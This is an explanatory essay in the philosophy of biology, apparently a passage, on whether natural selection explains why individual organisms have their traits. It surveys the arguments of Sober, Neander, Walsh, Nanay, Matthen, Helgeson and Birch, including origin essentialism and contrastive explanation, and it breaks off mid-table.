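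Neander thought that Sober had ignored how repeated selection changes the odds of later variants. Sober thought that Neander had explained which traits and organisms come into existence, when he had asked why a particular organism has a trait it might have lacked. Both complaints have some merit. Helgeson agrees with Neander that the purely negative view of selection is wrong, but he does not find that view in Sober's reasoning. Walsh went further and accused Neander of changing the subject.

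Biologists who study how complex traits arise can often leave this dispute unresolved. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* takes from the exchange only the claim about cumulative selection that both sides accept. Its author leans towards Neander but says the paper does not need to decide who is right.

Later writers have mostly concluded, though, that cumulative selection makes no difference to the dispute about individuals. Witteveen counts Neander among the critics who assume that, had selection favoured a different trait, the same organism would have been born to a different parent and inherited that trait instead. If we allow this, Sober's family tree is enough to refute him after a single round of selection. If we don't, even a thousand rounds of cumulative selection would not produce a case in which the same organism has the other trait.

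## Whether selection creates new traits or only sorts them

When Neander accused Sober of treating selection as a sieve, she joined an older dispute among biologists. Since Darwin's time, some have held that selection creates new kinds of organism, and others that mutation creates them and selection only removes the failures. Defenders of the Negative View can give up the sieve picture without giving up anything else they believe, so evidence that selection is creative need not count against their view.

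### The sieve and its critics

The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries wrote in 1906 that natural selection is "only a sieve, and not a force of nature" (quoted in Godfrey-Smith, *Evolution and Natural Selection*). Because a variant has to exist before anything can sort it, he concluded that selection has nothing to do with the single steps of evolution. The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan agreed. According to *Probabilistic causation and the explanatory role of natural selection* (Razeto-Barry and Frick, 2011), he held in 1932 that without selection all the known forms of life would still exist, along with a vast number of others that selection has destroyed. Neander argued against this picture of an unpruned tree.

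The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould called the creativity of selection the "essence of Darwinism". Beatty (2013), in *The Creativity of Natural Selection?*, agrees that whether selection is creative has been a central question in evolutionary biology, but says that Darwin answered it very differently from the biologists who later combined his theory with genetics. In a two-part history with the same title, Beatty discusses the early critics who called themselves mutationists, and separates two meanings of "creative". One is that selection, rather than mutation, starts evolutionary change. The other, which Neander's argument concerns, is that selection is responsible for the presence of the variation it works on.

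In 1929 Hermann Muller, another geneticist, gave the first clear account of how selection could affect that supply, along the lines that Neander later followed. Fisher described selection as "a mechanism for generating an exceedingly high degree of improbability". The biologist Ernst Mayr divided selection into two steps, the production of variation and the sorting of it, so he counted mutation as part of selection. Razeto-Barry and Frick list him among the defenders of the view that selection is creative, along with Dawkins and the geneticist Francisco Ayala, and report that several of these writers thought its creativity was Darwin's greatest discovery. But Razeto-Barry and Frick found only ten pages on the subject in eight general textbooks of evolutionary biology, and four of the books had none.

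Some popular illustrations have made the idea look worse than it is. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson imagined someone trying to spell "cat" by drawing letters from a pool, putting back any c, a or t drawn in a wrong combination and throwing away the other letters, so that "cat" soon turns up. Michael Behe, a critic of evolutionary theory, objected that such stories assume the result and then find it probable. Razeto-Barry and Frick think this is a fair criticism of the illustration, which has the same flaw as Neander's lottery. They propose a comparison that doesn't name a target in advance, which is to ask how likely it is that traits like those on Earth would arise in a world where no mutation affects survival or breeding.

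### What selection adds to mutation

Godfrey-Smith argues that selection alone can keep good variants but cannot produce new ones, while mutation alone produces new variants indiscriminately and has almost no chance of producing an eye. Together they can produce eyes and brains. He doesn't object to saying that only the combination is creative. But selection changes what mutation is likely to produce, so he rejects the view that mutation explains the origin of traits while selection explains only their distribution.

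He also thinks the sieve is a poor image, because selection multiplies some variants as well as removing others, and only the multiplying helps to create anything. Suppose that 10 rabbits in 100 have a genetic plan that is one mutation short of some new organ. A drought kills 80 of the other 90. The plan's share has risen from a tenth to a half, but there are still only ten rabbits in which the missing mutation could occur. If those ten then multiply to fifty, the mutation has five times as many chances to occur in each generation. Numbers can also grow without much selection. When rabbits overran Australia, many of the less fit ones multiplied too, and such growth gives every variant more opportunities to mutate.

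Razeto-Barry and Frick treat a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. By this standard, selection does not help to cause a trait that arises by a single mutation. Mutations do not become more frequent because they would be useful, so the chance of this one is the same whether or not selection would favour the result. The verdict is different for a trait that needs several mutations, because selection makes the earlier ones more likely to spread. In a population of N organisms, each with one copy of the gene, a new mutation that makes no difference to survival takes over with probability 1/N. For one with an advantage s, the probability is

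(1 − e<sup>−2s</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2Ns</sup>).

With 100 organisms and a 5 per cent advantage, these come to 1 in 100 and about 1 in 10, the figures for G2 in Neander's example. Now take a trait that needs four mutations, each of which arises once, in its turn. Three of them have to spread before the fourth can complete the trait. By luck alone this happens one time in a million, and with selection about one time in 1,200. (Razeto-Barry and Frick's own formula includes the spread of the last mutation too, but that is part of the trait's later success, not its origin.)

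The calculation treats each mutation as useful regardless of the organism's other mutations, which is simpler than most real cases. It also shows only what selection could do. Razeto-Barry and Frick warn that assuming every mutation behind a real trait was advantageous would be circular. Some biologists think that complex traits can build up through steps that don't affect survival, or that networks of genes fall into orderly patterns by themselves. A few argue that new complexity appears mainly when selection relaxes.

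### Walsh's two readings

Suppose that selection did create the human thumb in the way Neander describes. Denis Walsh asked what follows about individuals in *The Scope of Selection* (1998), and Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, sets out his answer in full. Walsh noticed that the sentence "selection explains why someone in this lineage has a thumb" can make either of two claims:

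- **The lineage claim:** selection explains why there is anyone in the lineage with a thumb.
- **The individual claim:** there is someone in the lineage of whom selection explains why he or she has a thumb.

In logical notation, E stands for natural selection, P for the lineage, F for having the trait, and ∃x for "there is at least one x such that". The lineage claim is then

E explains why ∃x (x ∈ P & Fx),

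and the individual claim is

∃x (x ∈ P & E explains why Fx).

The individual claim uses the same symbols as the lineage claim, but puts "E explains why" inside the brackets. The lineage claim can be true when the individual claim is false. Suppose a raffle organiser keeps drawing numbers until one comes up that somebody has bought. This rule explains why somebody won the hamper, but not why any particular person did. Maria won because her number came out, and if it had stayed in the drum, someone else would have won.

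On Walsh's account, the same holds for thumbs. If selection had not spread the early parts of the genetic plan, there would very probably be no thumbs, so selection helps to explain why people with thumbs exist at all. Maria has hers because she inherited the finished plan. As with the first organism to have G3, selection did not make the last mutation any more likely in the ancestor where it occurred.

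When a question describes an individual, it can be unclear whether it is about that individual or about whoever fits the description. Suppose Maria was the first baby born in Leeds this year, and someone asks why the first baby born in Leeds this year has thumbs. If they mean whichever baby came first, selection is part of the answer, because with a different evolutionary history some other baby would have come first, and it might have had no thumbs. If they mean Maria in particular, which is the kind of question Sober asked, what the other baby would have been like is irrelevant.

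### Why the Negative View can accept creation

Whether a lineage has any thumbs is a fact about the lineage. A defender of the Negative View can therefore say that selection explains why thumbs exist, and even that no thumb would have existed without it, while denying that it explains Maria's own thumb.

Walsh took this position himself. Razeto-Barry and Frick list his 1998 paper both among works that accept the creativity of selection and among works that defend the Negative View. They suspect that Sober had never considered where traits come from when Neander took him to be denying that selection could create them. Sober confirmed that he had not been writing about the origin of traits in comments published in 2020, which Cheng cites.

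In *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?* (2005), Nanay separates two arguments against selectional explanations of adaptation. The first is that selection is a negative force, so it explains why the losers are gone but not why the survivors have their traits. The second is that selection happens to populations, whereas an adaptation belongs to an individual. Neander's account of cumulative selection is a good reply to the first argument. Someone who accepts everything Neander says about mutation can still make the second, because it doesn't assume that selection is only a negative force.

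Writers kept confusing the two issues after Walsh separated them. Cheng finds the same confusion in Martínez and Moya's *Selection and Multi-Level Causation* (2011), which tries to defend the Positive View using the idea that a whole can act causally on its parts.

### Five things that selection might explain

Razeto-Barry and Frick count five things that writers have asked selection to explain. The table applies them to thumbs and gives their verdicts.

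| What selection might explain | The question about thumbs | Razeto-Barry and Frick's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Why did thumbs become common? | Yes |
| Maintenance | Why have they stayed common? | Yes |
| Origin | Why were there ever any thumbs? | Yes, if they needed several useful mutations |
| Trait identity | Why does Maria have a thumb rather than lack one? | No, with some exceptions |
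| Individual existence | Why is there such a person as Maria? | Perhaps, but the effect is negligible |

Neander's persistence question, why the plan for a thumb spread and stayed, combines propagation and maintenance, but a trait can spread without being maintained. A gene that makes bacteria resistant to an antibiotic may take over a population while the drug is present. Once doctors stop using the drug, the gene will probably disappear, because resistance usually puts bacteria at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. The sieve picture fits maintenance quite well. Maintenance removes harmful new variants and leaves the population as it was, so later mutations have nothing new to build on. Naturalists knew about this kind of selection before Darwin, whose innovation was to see that selection could also change a species.

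Razeto-Barry and Frick count an individual's existence among the four things that selection can explain, but later call the idea far-fetched. Maria exists only because, in every generation of her ancestry, particular people met and one sperm rather than another reached the egg. They think selection has a tiny influence compared with these accidents. This does not undermine the Negative View, which only needs to deny that selection explains her traits.

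Razeto-Barry and Frick side with Sober on trait identity, but for their own reason. Some defenders of the Negative View argue that Maria's parents determine her genes and her genes determine her traits, so there is no possible Maria without a thumb to ask about. Razeto-Barry and Frick reply that the question makes sense because genes do not settle everything, and something could have disturbed her growth in the womb. They answer that, given that Maria exists, she is generally as likely to have a thumb with selection as without it. The exceptions are cases in which selection changes the surroundings in which an individual grows up.

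### What remains of Neander's argument

Patrick Forber's *On the Explanatory Roles of Natural Selection* (2005) also separates the origin of traits from the traits of individuals. Forber thought that selection can explain how traits originate, usually when they depend on many genes or at least on a lot of DNA. On the traits of individuals, according to Cheng, he held that the Negative View is only as plausible as the doctrine that an organism could not have had different parents, which he regarded as metaphysics rather than science. Razeto-Barry and Frick list him as a defender of the Positive View, but with a question mark.

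Neander held that if selection does not explain how traits originate, then it does not explain why individuals have them. Even if this is right, it does not follow that if selection does explain how traits originate, it also explains why individuals have them. By showing that selection can be creative, Neander removed one reason for doubting the Positive View, but she still needed a reason for accepting it.

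Cheng shows how much of Neander's view can be kept. Maria can have a thumb only if Maria exists and there is such a trait as a thumb. If we ask why this whole state of affairs holds rather than not, anything that helps to explain the existence of thumbs is part of the answer, and so Neander is right. Cheng considers this question as legitimate as Sober's, and thinks the choice between them depends on what we want to know.

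It is easy to find things that help to explain why Maria exists and has a thumb. If her parents met because of a late bus, the bus is part of the explanation. Neander could reply that the bus is relevant only to Maria's existence, whereas selection for the early parts of the thumb is relevant to the thumb. That difference makes selection a much better explanation than the bus, but selection still doesn't explain why Maria has a thumb rather than lacking one.

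To answer that question, a defender of Neander has to challenge what Walsh holds fixed. According to Walsh, when we ask why Maria has a thumb, we take for granted that she and her ancestors existed, and given those facts, no amount of selection, cumulative or not, affects whether she has one. The defender can ask why we must hold her ancestors fixed. We can easily imagine Maria with a different job or in a different town. If she could also have been born into a lineage in which the plan for a thumb never came together, then selection could make the difference between Maria with a thumb and Maria without one, and the individual claim would be true of her. The defender would still have to explain what makes that thumbless child of other parents Maria rather than somebody else.

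## Whether the same organism could have had different parents

Sober's family-tree argument assumes, without saying so, that organism 4 could only have been the offspring of organism 3. Birch explains in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* that without this assumption, the argument shows only that organism 3 would have had no offspring with B if selection had favoured B. Organism 4 might still have been born to organism 2.

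Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, connected this hidden premise with origin essentialism, the doctrine that an individual could not have had different parents. Metaphysicians had been arguing about it for thirty years. Pust argued that Neander's and Matthen's cases for the Positive View fail because they conflict with this doctrine, and that Sober relies on it too.

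### Kripke on the Queen's parents

The philosopher Saul Kripke made the doctrine famous in lectures at Princeton in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. He asked whether Queen Elizabeth II, given that she was the child of George VI and his wife, could instead have been the daughter of the American president Harry Truman and his wife. This is different from asking whether we might be wrong about who her parents were, since historians could conceivably discover that she was a Truman all along. We can easily imagine a life in which the Queen never came to the throne. But if we imagine the Trumans having a daughter who looks just like her, Kripke thought, we are imagining another woman.

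He also asked whether a carpenter who made a table from one block of wood could have made that same table from a different block. The carpenter could have made two tables, one from each block, and the table from the second block would then not have been the original table. It is hard to see why it would have been the original if he had left the first block unused. The same reasoning applies to Sober's tree. If organisms 2 and 3 had both bred, the offspring of organism 2 would have lived alongside organism 4, so it would have been a different individual. There seems to be no reason to count that offspring as organism 4 if organism 3 had died young instead.

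Someone could reply that which individual a thing is does depend on what else exists. Philosophers still disagree about such arguments. Pust cites Graeme Forbes and Colin McGinn in support of the doctrine, but also cites Teresa Robertson, who criticised the arguments of Forbes and others in 1998. Witteveen draws on a 2015 article by Sartorelli to warn that metaphysicians have confused questions about living and non-living things, so an objection that works for chairs and tables may not work for organisms. The same caution applies to arguments for the doctrine, including the one about the table.

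Many people feel that they could have had other parents. Someone who wonders what it would have been like to be a medieval peasant's child seems to be wondering about something possible. Following Forbes, Pust suggests that they may be picturing the self as a kind of soul that could have gone into a different body. But evolutionary biology only needs an account of organisms, and Pust thinks origin essentialism is harder to resist when applied only to them.

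In other settings the doctrine agrees with what most people would say. A couple who put off having a baby for a year will have a different child from the one they would have had. Derek Parfit based an ethical puzzle on this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Pust cites. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby and the baby gets a poor start in life, it seems that she should have waited. Yet waiting would not have been better for that baby, who would never have existed. Natural selection also affects who breeds, when and with whom, and so it affects who is born.

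### Why a population can keep its identity

The Negative View also needs a rule for when a population remains the same one, and Pust noticed that this rule can't be as strict as the rule for organisms. Mathematicians define a set by its members, so replacing one member gives a different set. If the wolves of a region were a set, any change in selection that led to the birth of different wolves would have produced a different population. Selection could then never explain why this population consists mostly of long-legged wolves rather than short-legged ones. Walsh had treated populations as sets, but Pust thinks defenders of the Negative View must not.

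They should say instead that a population could have had different members and still been the same population, as a football club could have had different players. When Sober talks about the third generation in his tree, he means whichever organisms come third. This is a sensible way to talk about populations, but it means that part of the contrast between what selection explains about populations and about individuals comes from how we identify each, because on origin essentialism an organism could not have had different parents.

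### A case with one parent in common

In Sober's tree, the organism with G and the one that might have existed with B have no parent in common, so few people would consider them the same individual. In 1999 Mohan Matthen described a case where the answer is less obvious. As Helgeson presents it, each organism has two copies of a gene, one from each parent, and each copy is either B or b. The mother has two copies of b (bb) and survives whatever happens. Selection acts against BB organisms, so she mates with a bb male and their offspring is bb. Had selection acted against bb instead, she would have mated with a BB male and their offspring would have been Bb.

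Selection has therefore determined which male she mates with. The offspring gets a b from her either way, and only the copy from the father differs. If the offspring with Bb would have been the same individual that in fact has bb, then selection explains why that individual has bb rather than Bb, which is what Sober denied. Matthen noted that Neander had hinted at this argument when she remarked that our ancestors could mate with the partners they did only because they did not mate with others, including those that selection eliminated.

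But Pust gives a short proof that having one parent in common cannot be enough to make two possible offspring the same individual. Suppose that Maria's parents are Ana and Luis, and that any child of either of them would have been Maria. If Ana had had a daughter with Pedro, and Luis a daughter with Carmen, both girls would have been Maria, but they would have been two people. Requiring the same mother wouldn't help, because Ana could have had one daughter with Pedro and another with Luis.

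Matthen suggested a different rule, which treats an organism as a container for a collection of genes. A jar is the same jar whether we fill it with red sweets or green ones. On this rule, the offspring of the other mating would be the same container with a B in it, and selection would help explain what the container holds.

### What are the containers?

Lewens (2001), in *Sex and selection*, asked what these containers could be. If they are abstract, mere possibilities for an organism, then the offspring of an asexual organism also fills one, and selection would explain individuals' traits with or without sex. Matthen had claimed this only for sexual reproduction, so Lewens thought the abstract reading implied more than Matthen wanted.

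If the containers are concrete things instead, they can only be eggs and sperm, which exist before mating and then combine with another cell's genes. Lewens agrees that selection can explain why a particular egg combined with a sperm carrying b rather than one carrying B. But he points out that this is not the same as explaining why an organism has a trait, because it is a fact about an egg, and the organism does not exist yet.

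Perhaps an organism is its egg at a later stage, as a frog is a tadpole at a later stage. The egg is a better candidate than the sperm because it supplies nearly all the material of the first cell. On this view, whoever grew from Maria's egg would have been Maria, even with a different father, and Matthen's example might work after all. The view would not help Neander, though, because hundreds of generations of different selection would have changed which females existed to produce eggs. Only selection that acts after the egg has formed could give the same egg a different father. The view could therefore save, at most, a version of the Positive View about mate choice in the last generation, which leaves out the long history that is supposed to explain thumbs.

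In *Origins Are Not Essences in Evolutionary Systematics* (2002), Matthen accepts Lewens's point that he should not have restricted his argument to sexual reproduction. Once he drops the restriction, it is no longer an objection that the abstract reading also covers asexual organisms. But according to Cheng, Lewens also complained that the abstract reading makes identity largely arbitrary. Suppose that, in Sober's tree, organism 3 had died childless and organism 2 had had two offspring with B. Neither offspring would be more like organism 4 than the other, so we could only decide arbitrarily which was organism 4 and which was organism 5. Cheng reports that Matthen rejected Lewens's criticism of the containers, but Cheng himself finds the notion of a container vague.

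### Does population genetics need the doctrine?

Matthen's main complaint, which does not depend on the containers, was that Sober's side had committed itself to a "highly metaphysical" proposition at odds with the methods of population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change. In the wolf example, we can calculate next year's share of long-legged wolves from this year's share and the average number of offspring of each kind, without knowing whether a particular wolf could have had other parents. Matthen concluded that the assumption was gratuitous, and that a philosopher should not limit what a theory explains by adding a doctrine the theory does not need.

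Cheng replies that the models of population genetics support neither side, because they describe types, such as genotypes and versions of a gene, and do not follow particular organisms. They don't imply that organism 4 had to be the offspring of organism 3, or that it could have been the offspring of organism 2. The theory therefore gives us no reason to accept or reject origin essentialism, so it can't support the same-individual counterfactual that Matthen wants.

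In 2003 Matthen gave further reasons for ignoring the doctrine, which he summarises in an abstract on PhilArchive. One is that the distribution of traits in a population depends entirely on causal links between individuals, so selection must affect individuals. This is true, but Sober agrees that selection affects which individuals survive, how many offspring they have and whether those offspring exist. Matthen needs to show that selection also affects the traits of an individual that would have existed anyway, and the dependence of populations on individuals does not show this.

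He also argued that even if some individuals have what he calls thick essences, those individuals lie outside the domain of the theory of natural selection. An individual's essence is whatever it could not have lacked, and a thick essence would presumably include substantial facts such as who the individual's parents were. If he is right and Maria has a thick essence, the theory does not deal with Maria as the particular person she is, which Sober could readily accept. Defenders of the Positive View would then need a thinner kind of individual, and a reason to think that we are asking about that kind when we ask why Maria has a thumb.

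In his 2002 article, Matthen also argued that origin essentialism about organisms leads to an undesirable doctrine about species. In earlier drafts, he had claimed that systematists, the biologists who classify organisms, are committed to this doctrine because they group organisms largely by descent. He withdrew the claim because grouping organisms by their actual descent implies nothing about what descent they could have had. Cheng reports that Pust, in his 2004 reply, denied that origin essentialism has the unacceptable consequences Matthen attributed to it, and defended the view that it leads to the Negative View.

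Pust had already pointed out that refuting origin essentialism would not establish the Positive View. If Maria could have had other parents, we would still need the correct rule of identity to tell which children in an imagined history would have been her. Witteveen adds that even if Maria could have been the child of thumbless parents, a defender of the Positive View must show that different selection would have made her their child, rather than causing her never to exist. Nobody has explained how selection could have made her their child.

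### Why the Positive View needs a rule too

Until Helgeson's 2015 article, most writers assumed that only the Negative View needed a theory of identity. Forber had even presented not needing one as a basic commitment of the Positive View. Helgeson argues that both views need one, because Sober's question mentions the same organism on both sides of "rather than". Anyone who says that selection explains why Maria has a thumb rather than lacking one claims that some thumbless person in another possible history would have been Maria.

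The two sides need different kinds of rule. To show that two possible organisms are different individuals, we need only show that they fail a necessary condition, or requirement, for being the same individual. Origin essentialism supplies such a condition. To show that they are the same individual, we need a sufficient condition, one that guarantees they are the same. Having the same parents is not sufficient, since sisters have the same parents. Coming from the same egg and sperm isn't sufficient either, because identical twins do. Nor is having the same genes, since organisms 4 and 5 in Sober's tree have the same genes but are different organisms.

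This is why Helgeson thinks Birch does not escape the problem by granting origin essentialism and attacking a different premise. Birch still has to describe a situation in which the same organism has another trait, and shared ancestry does not guarantee that the organism is the same. But the Positive View is only the claim that selection *sometimes* explains an individual's traits, so its defenders just need a partial rule that gives the correct result in one convincing example.

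### Had I trained harder

It may seem pedantic to ask for a rule for deciding whether an organism in an imagined case is the same one that actually exists. People say, "If I had trained harder, I might have finished that half-marathon," and nobody asks them to prove that the runner who finishes would have been them. Someone could argue that we should likewise accept the claim that a giraffe would have had a shorter neck if nature had selected differently, without asking for proof that it would have been the same giraffe.

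Helgeson replies that even in everyday talk we do not accept just any claim about identity. Suppose he tells us that he arrived at work at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he did not die in his sleep. We ask how he would have arrived at 9:30 if he had died, and he shows us imaginary security footage of his colleague Charlotte walking in then. He says the person is him, but we would answer that it is Charlotte.

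He suggests that we usually rely on physical and psychological continuity over time. You are the person who signed your lease six months ago because a continuous life connects the two of you. An imagined history normally matches the real one up to some moment and then branches off. We can trace the runner who finishes the half-marathon back to the day she decided to train harder, and before that day her life is the same as the actual runner's. The same kind of continuity connects a neural network at one training step with the network at the next.

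With evolution, the two histories diverge long before Maria exists. Suppose that Maria was born in 1990, and imagine that selection had acted differently on her ancestors for the hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, before that. In this imagined history, a thumbless woman is also born in 1990. Her life began at her conception, more than two thousand years after the histories diverged, and it shares no stage with Maria's. Continuity shows that the half-marathon runner is Maria, but it gives no reason to think that the thumbless woman is.

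This also does not depend on the huge timescale of real adaptations. Sober's and Matthen's examples need only two generations, and in both, selection acts on the parents before the offspring exists. Continuity therefore does not support the claim that the two possible offspring are one individual. It does not prove that they are different either, so defenders of the Negative View have to appeal to something else, such as origin essentialism. Helgeson says that intuitions about such cases vary and that different considerations favor different answers.

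The metaphysician David Lewis thought that questions about origins have no single right answer. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), which Matthen cites, he remarked that it makes sense to ask how things would be if a stork had brought Saul Kripke, and that asking this creates a context in which origins are not essential. Lewis also held that "Maria might have had no thumb" is true if someone relevantly similar to her in another possible situation has none. Pust thinks his argument works just as well on Lewis's account of possibility.

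Lewis's remark does not give the Positive View an easy way out. If the context allows it, we can suppose that Maria was the thumbless child of other parents. But that child is Maria because we stipulated it, not because selection changed, just as we know which baby in the stork story is Kripke only by stipulation. We could equally have stipulated that Maria was the child next door, who has thumbs.

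### Explanations in a chain

Identity also affects the argument that leads from the origin of the thumb to Maria's thumb. Helgeson (2020), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, calls this argument an explanatory chain. It holds that selection explains why the plan for a thumb existed in an earlier population, and that the plan's existence there explains why Maria inherited it, so selection explains why she has a thumb. Helgeson uses a version of the trolley problem to show how such chains can fail.

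A runaway trolley is heading for five workers. You pull a lever that sends it down another track, where it kills one worker, and the next day there is a funeral. Pulling the lever explains why one worker died rather than five, and the worker's death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever does not explain why there was a funeral rather than none, because if you had not pulled it there would have been five funerals. The two explanations cannot be combined because the first compares one death with five, while the second compares one death with none.

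Neander's chain has a similar fault if origin essentialism is true. Its first step compares the actual earlier population with one that lacked the plan because selection had been different. That population would not have contained all of Maria's ancestors, since those who had the plan would not have existed. The second step compares Maria with a Maria who lacks a thumb because her ancestors lacked the plan, so it needs a population that contains all of her ancestors. Both steps refer to a population without the plan, but it cannot be the same population. Helgeson calls the assumption here "ancestor essentialism" because philosophers use "origin essentialism" for several different claims.

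The chain could be repaired with a rule that allows the same ancestors to have had other parents and lacked the plan. Helgeson thinks that no one has proposed such a rule in enough detail to use, and that Matthen's containers are only a hint of one. In his view, defenders of the Positive View must develop a theory of identity, find an argument that does not use chains, or stop claiming to contradict Sober.

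They could do the last by asking why Maria has a thumb, without adding "rather than lacking one". Helgeson finds that several of them, including Neander and Nanay, often write as if this were their question. Their arguments on this question need no theory of identity, as far as he has shown, and Sober could accept their conclusion. But Neander did not always write this way. Pust quotes a passage from her 1995 rejoinder in which she describes Sober as denying that selection explains why we have opposable thumbs "as opposed to some other trait", and Pust takes this to be the view she rejects.

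Where selection acts before an individual exists, nobody can settle Sober's own question without some rule of identity, though neither side needs a complete theory. The Negative View requires only the judgement that the child of other parents would have been somebody else, which Cheng takes as the default because it at least appears to agree with common sense. The Positive View requires a reason to call that child the same person, and the best candidate so far, the shared egg, applies only to the choice of a mate. The Negative View therefore has the advantage, provided Sober was right to require a possible history in which the same individual has the other trait because selection was different.

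## What it takes to explain why one individual has a trait

Sober's argument rests on a view about identity and a rule about explanation. According to the rule, selection explains why an individual has one trait rather than another only if that same individual would have had the other trait, had selection favoured it. Nanay argued for the Positive View without the contrast "rather than another", so he didn't try to meet this condition. Birch kept the contrast but argued that the rule is wrong. Neither argument requires that Maria could have had other parents.

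### Nanay's argument from limited food

Suppose an organism, x, inherited trait A from her mother. Her uncle had trait B, which suited their surroundings less well, and he died before he could breed. On Sober's view, x has A because a mutation produced it in her mother, who passed it on, and the uncle's death has nothing to do with it. In *Can Cumulative Selection Explain Adaptation?*, Nanay agrees that this would be right if food never ran out. But if there was only enough food for either the mother or the uncle, x's mother grew up only because her brother died. Otherwise, x could not have inherited A from her.

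Nanay repeats the argument for a whole population. The environment can feed 100 organisms, and all of them have B until a mutation produces A, which is fitter and eventually spreads to everyone. Each time an organism with B dies, there is more food for those with A, so their chances of surviving go up. (He allows for exceptions, for example if only the organisms with B can drive off a predator.) The argument then has three links:

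1. The chance that x has A depends on whether her mother survived and had A.
2. The chance that her mother survived depends on the deaths of organisms with B.
3. The chance of those deaths depends on selection for A over B.

Nanay concludes that x's having A depends on selection. He knows that dependence doesn't always carry through a chain, as with the boulder that made the hiker duck. He thinks it does in his own chain because he holds the laws of biology and the limit on resources fixed at every step.

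Nanay claims this only for cumulative selection, but the argument would also work after a single round of selection, since it doesn't depend on earlier mutations making later ones more likely. It does require resources to be scarce. Lewontin pointed out that if two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster becomes more common, although neither starves. Nanay doubts that this is selection, and adds that such growth uses up any surplus within a few generations.

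In one of two objections Nanay also considers, falling bricks kill his uncles, and the extra food helps his mother survive and pass on a useless trait, C. Nanay accepts that his having C then depends on the bricks, but this doesn't undermine his view, because the falling bricks are not a case of selection.

The other objection is harder to answer. Suppose x's mother had both A and an unrelated trait, C, and x inherited both. Selection for A helped the mother survive, so it seems to explain why x has C as well. Nanay replies that removing organisms with B does not generally help organisms with C unless A and C tend to occur together. But the second link in his chain was about x's mother, who had both traits, so anything that made her more likely to survive raised x's chances of inheriting A and C by the same amount. The argument has the same fault as the earlier one from your ancestors' appendix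 to your thumb.

### What the question takes for granted

Sober asked why x has A rather than B. Stegmann, in *What can natural selection explain?* (2010), objected that Nanay had left out the "rather than B". If x's mother had died young, x would not have had B, because x would never have existed.

How much selection affects x's chance of having trait A can depend on whether we take x's existence as given. Suppose x's mother has a 90 per cent chance of living to breed if conditions favour A, and a 50 per cent chance if they favour neither trait. If she breeds, she has one daughter, x, who always inherits A. Conditions that favour A then raise the chance that x exists and has A from 50 to 90 per cent. But the chance that x has A, given that x exists, is 100 per cent either way.

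Stegmann argued that selection can explain a kind of fact about individuals' traits that is missing from the usual list of things it explains, such as trait frequencies and the survival of particular organisms. He called these "trait facts", and thought that they justify the explanations biologists give when they study evolution over a few generations. He also warned that they are easy to confuse with a closely related kind of fact, presumably the contrast Sober had in mind.

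Later in 2010, Nanay restated his argument with the contrast included. He now claimed that x's having A rather than B depends on her mother's surviving to breed and having A, which in turn depends on selection against B. Stegmann and Helgeson both replied that the first claim is false, and Witteveen explains why with an analogy. If Sam's going ice skating rather than roller skating depends on freezing weather and sharp skates, then he must go roller skating whenever either condition fails. Similarly, if Nanay's claim were true, x would have to have B whenever her mother died before breeding or lacked A. She would have B if her mother had B and survived, but if her mother died before breeding, x would never have been born and so would have neither trait.

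Witteveen also offers a simpler diagnosis, that a question of the form "why this rather than that?" takes some things for granted, and an answer has to respect them. Someone who asks why Thom has blue eyes rather than brown takes it for granted that Thom exists, so an answer that begins "If Thom had not existed" answers a different question. This is partly hidden in English, because we don't say "Why does Thom have blue eyes rather than Thom have brown eyes?" Adding "given that Thom exists", which Witteveen takes from an earlier paper of Sober's, makes it clearer. Word order can do the same in Chinese, where Cheng suggests that Sober's question is clearest if "why" comes after the subject, roughly "Individual A, why does it have P rather than not-P?"

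### The whole fact and the contrast within it

In 2013 Helgeson concluded that Nanay was not addressing Sober's question. Cheng agrees, but asks which question Nanay did answer. Nanay's argument shows that selection helps to explain Maria's existence, and she could not have a thumb without existing. So selection helps to explain the whole fact that Maria has a thumb, if the alternative is simply that this is not true. Sober was interested in only one aspect of that fact, why she has a thumb rather than lacking one, and he took her existence for granted.

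Cheng takes the general idea from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a why-question has a topic and a set of alternatives, which he called its contrast class. Peter Achinstein's example is "Why is the American flag still there?" This could mean why the American flag is there rather than another country's, or why it is there rather than somewhere else. A strong flagpole might explain why the flag is there rather than somewhere else, but not why it is the American flag rather than another country's. Achinstein thought that once we specify which question we mean, our interests play no further role. Cheng replies that our interests still affect which causes are relevant, because they affect which question we ask.

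Nanay contrasts there being such a fact as x's having A with there being no such fact, and a change in selection can take us from one to the other. Sober contrasts x's having A with x's having B or some other trait. A change in selection takes us from x's having A to a situation in which x does not exist, which is not one of Sober's alternatives.

If Nanay's question was about the whole fact, he should also have accepted the objection about trait C. Selection for A helps explain why there is an organism, x, with C, because it helps explain why there is an x at all. By the same reasoning, selection for the appendix helps explain the whole fact that you exist and have a thumb. This is true but not very informative, and it probably wouldn't satisfy someone who wanted to know about your thumb.

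### Leaves on the line and a strike

Birch accepts the contrast. In *The Negative View of Natural Selection* he attacks the rule itself, which he treats as a special case of a more general one. If C and C* are alternative causes and E and E* alternative outcomes, the general rule is:

C rather than C* helps to explain E rather than E* only if E* would have occurred, had C* occurred.

He asks us to imagine someone who wants to travel from London to Paris when there are leaves on the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Either problem is enough to stop the journey, so removing only one would still leave the traveller in London. According to the rule, then, neither the leaves nor the strike explains why the traveller is in London rather than Paris, although obviously both do. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that there are two or more causes and each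 would have been enough on its own.

Birch thinks the same thing happens all the time in biology. Suppose a moth, M, is dark rather than pale because its parents had a gene for dark colouring, and selection against pale moths was so strong that M's parents would have died before breeding if they had been pale. If they had had the pale gene, M would never have existed, so it would not have been pale. The rule therefore implies that the parents' genes do not help to explain why M is dark. Birch finds this absurd and concludes that the rule is wrong. If it wrongly excludes parents' genes, it may also wrongly exclude selection.

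The table shows what would have happened to M in different circumstances, assuming that predators cause the selection and catch every moth of the colour they can see.

| | Predators catch pale moths | Predators catch dark moths | No predators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parents have the dark gene** | M exists and is dark (the actual case) | M never exists | M exists and is dark |
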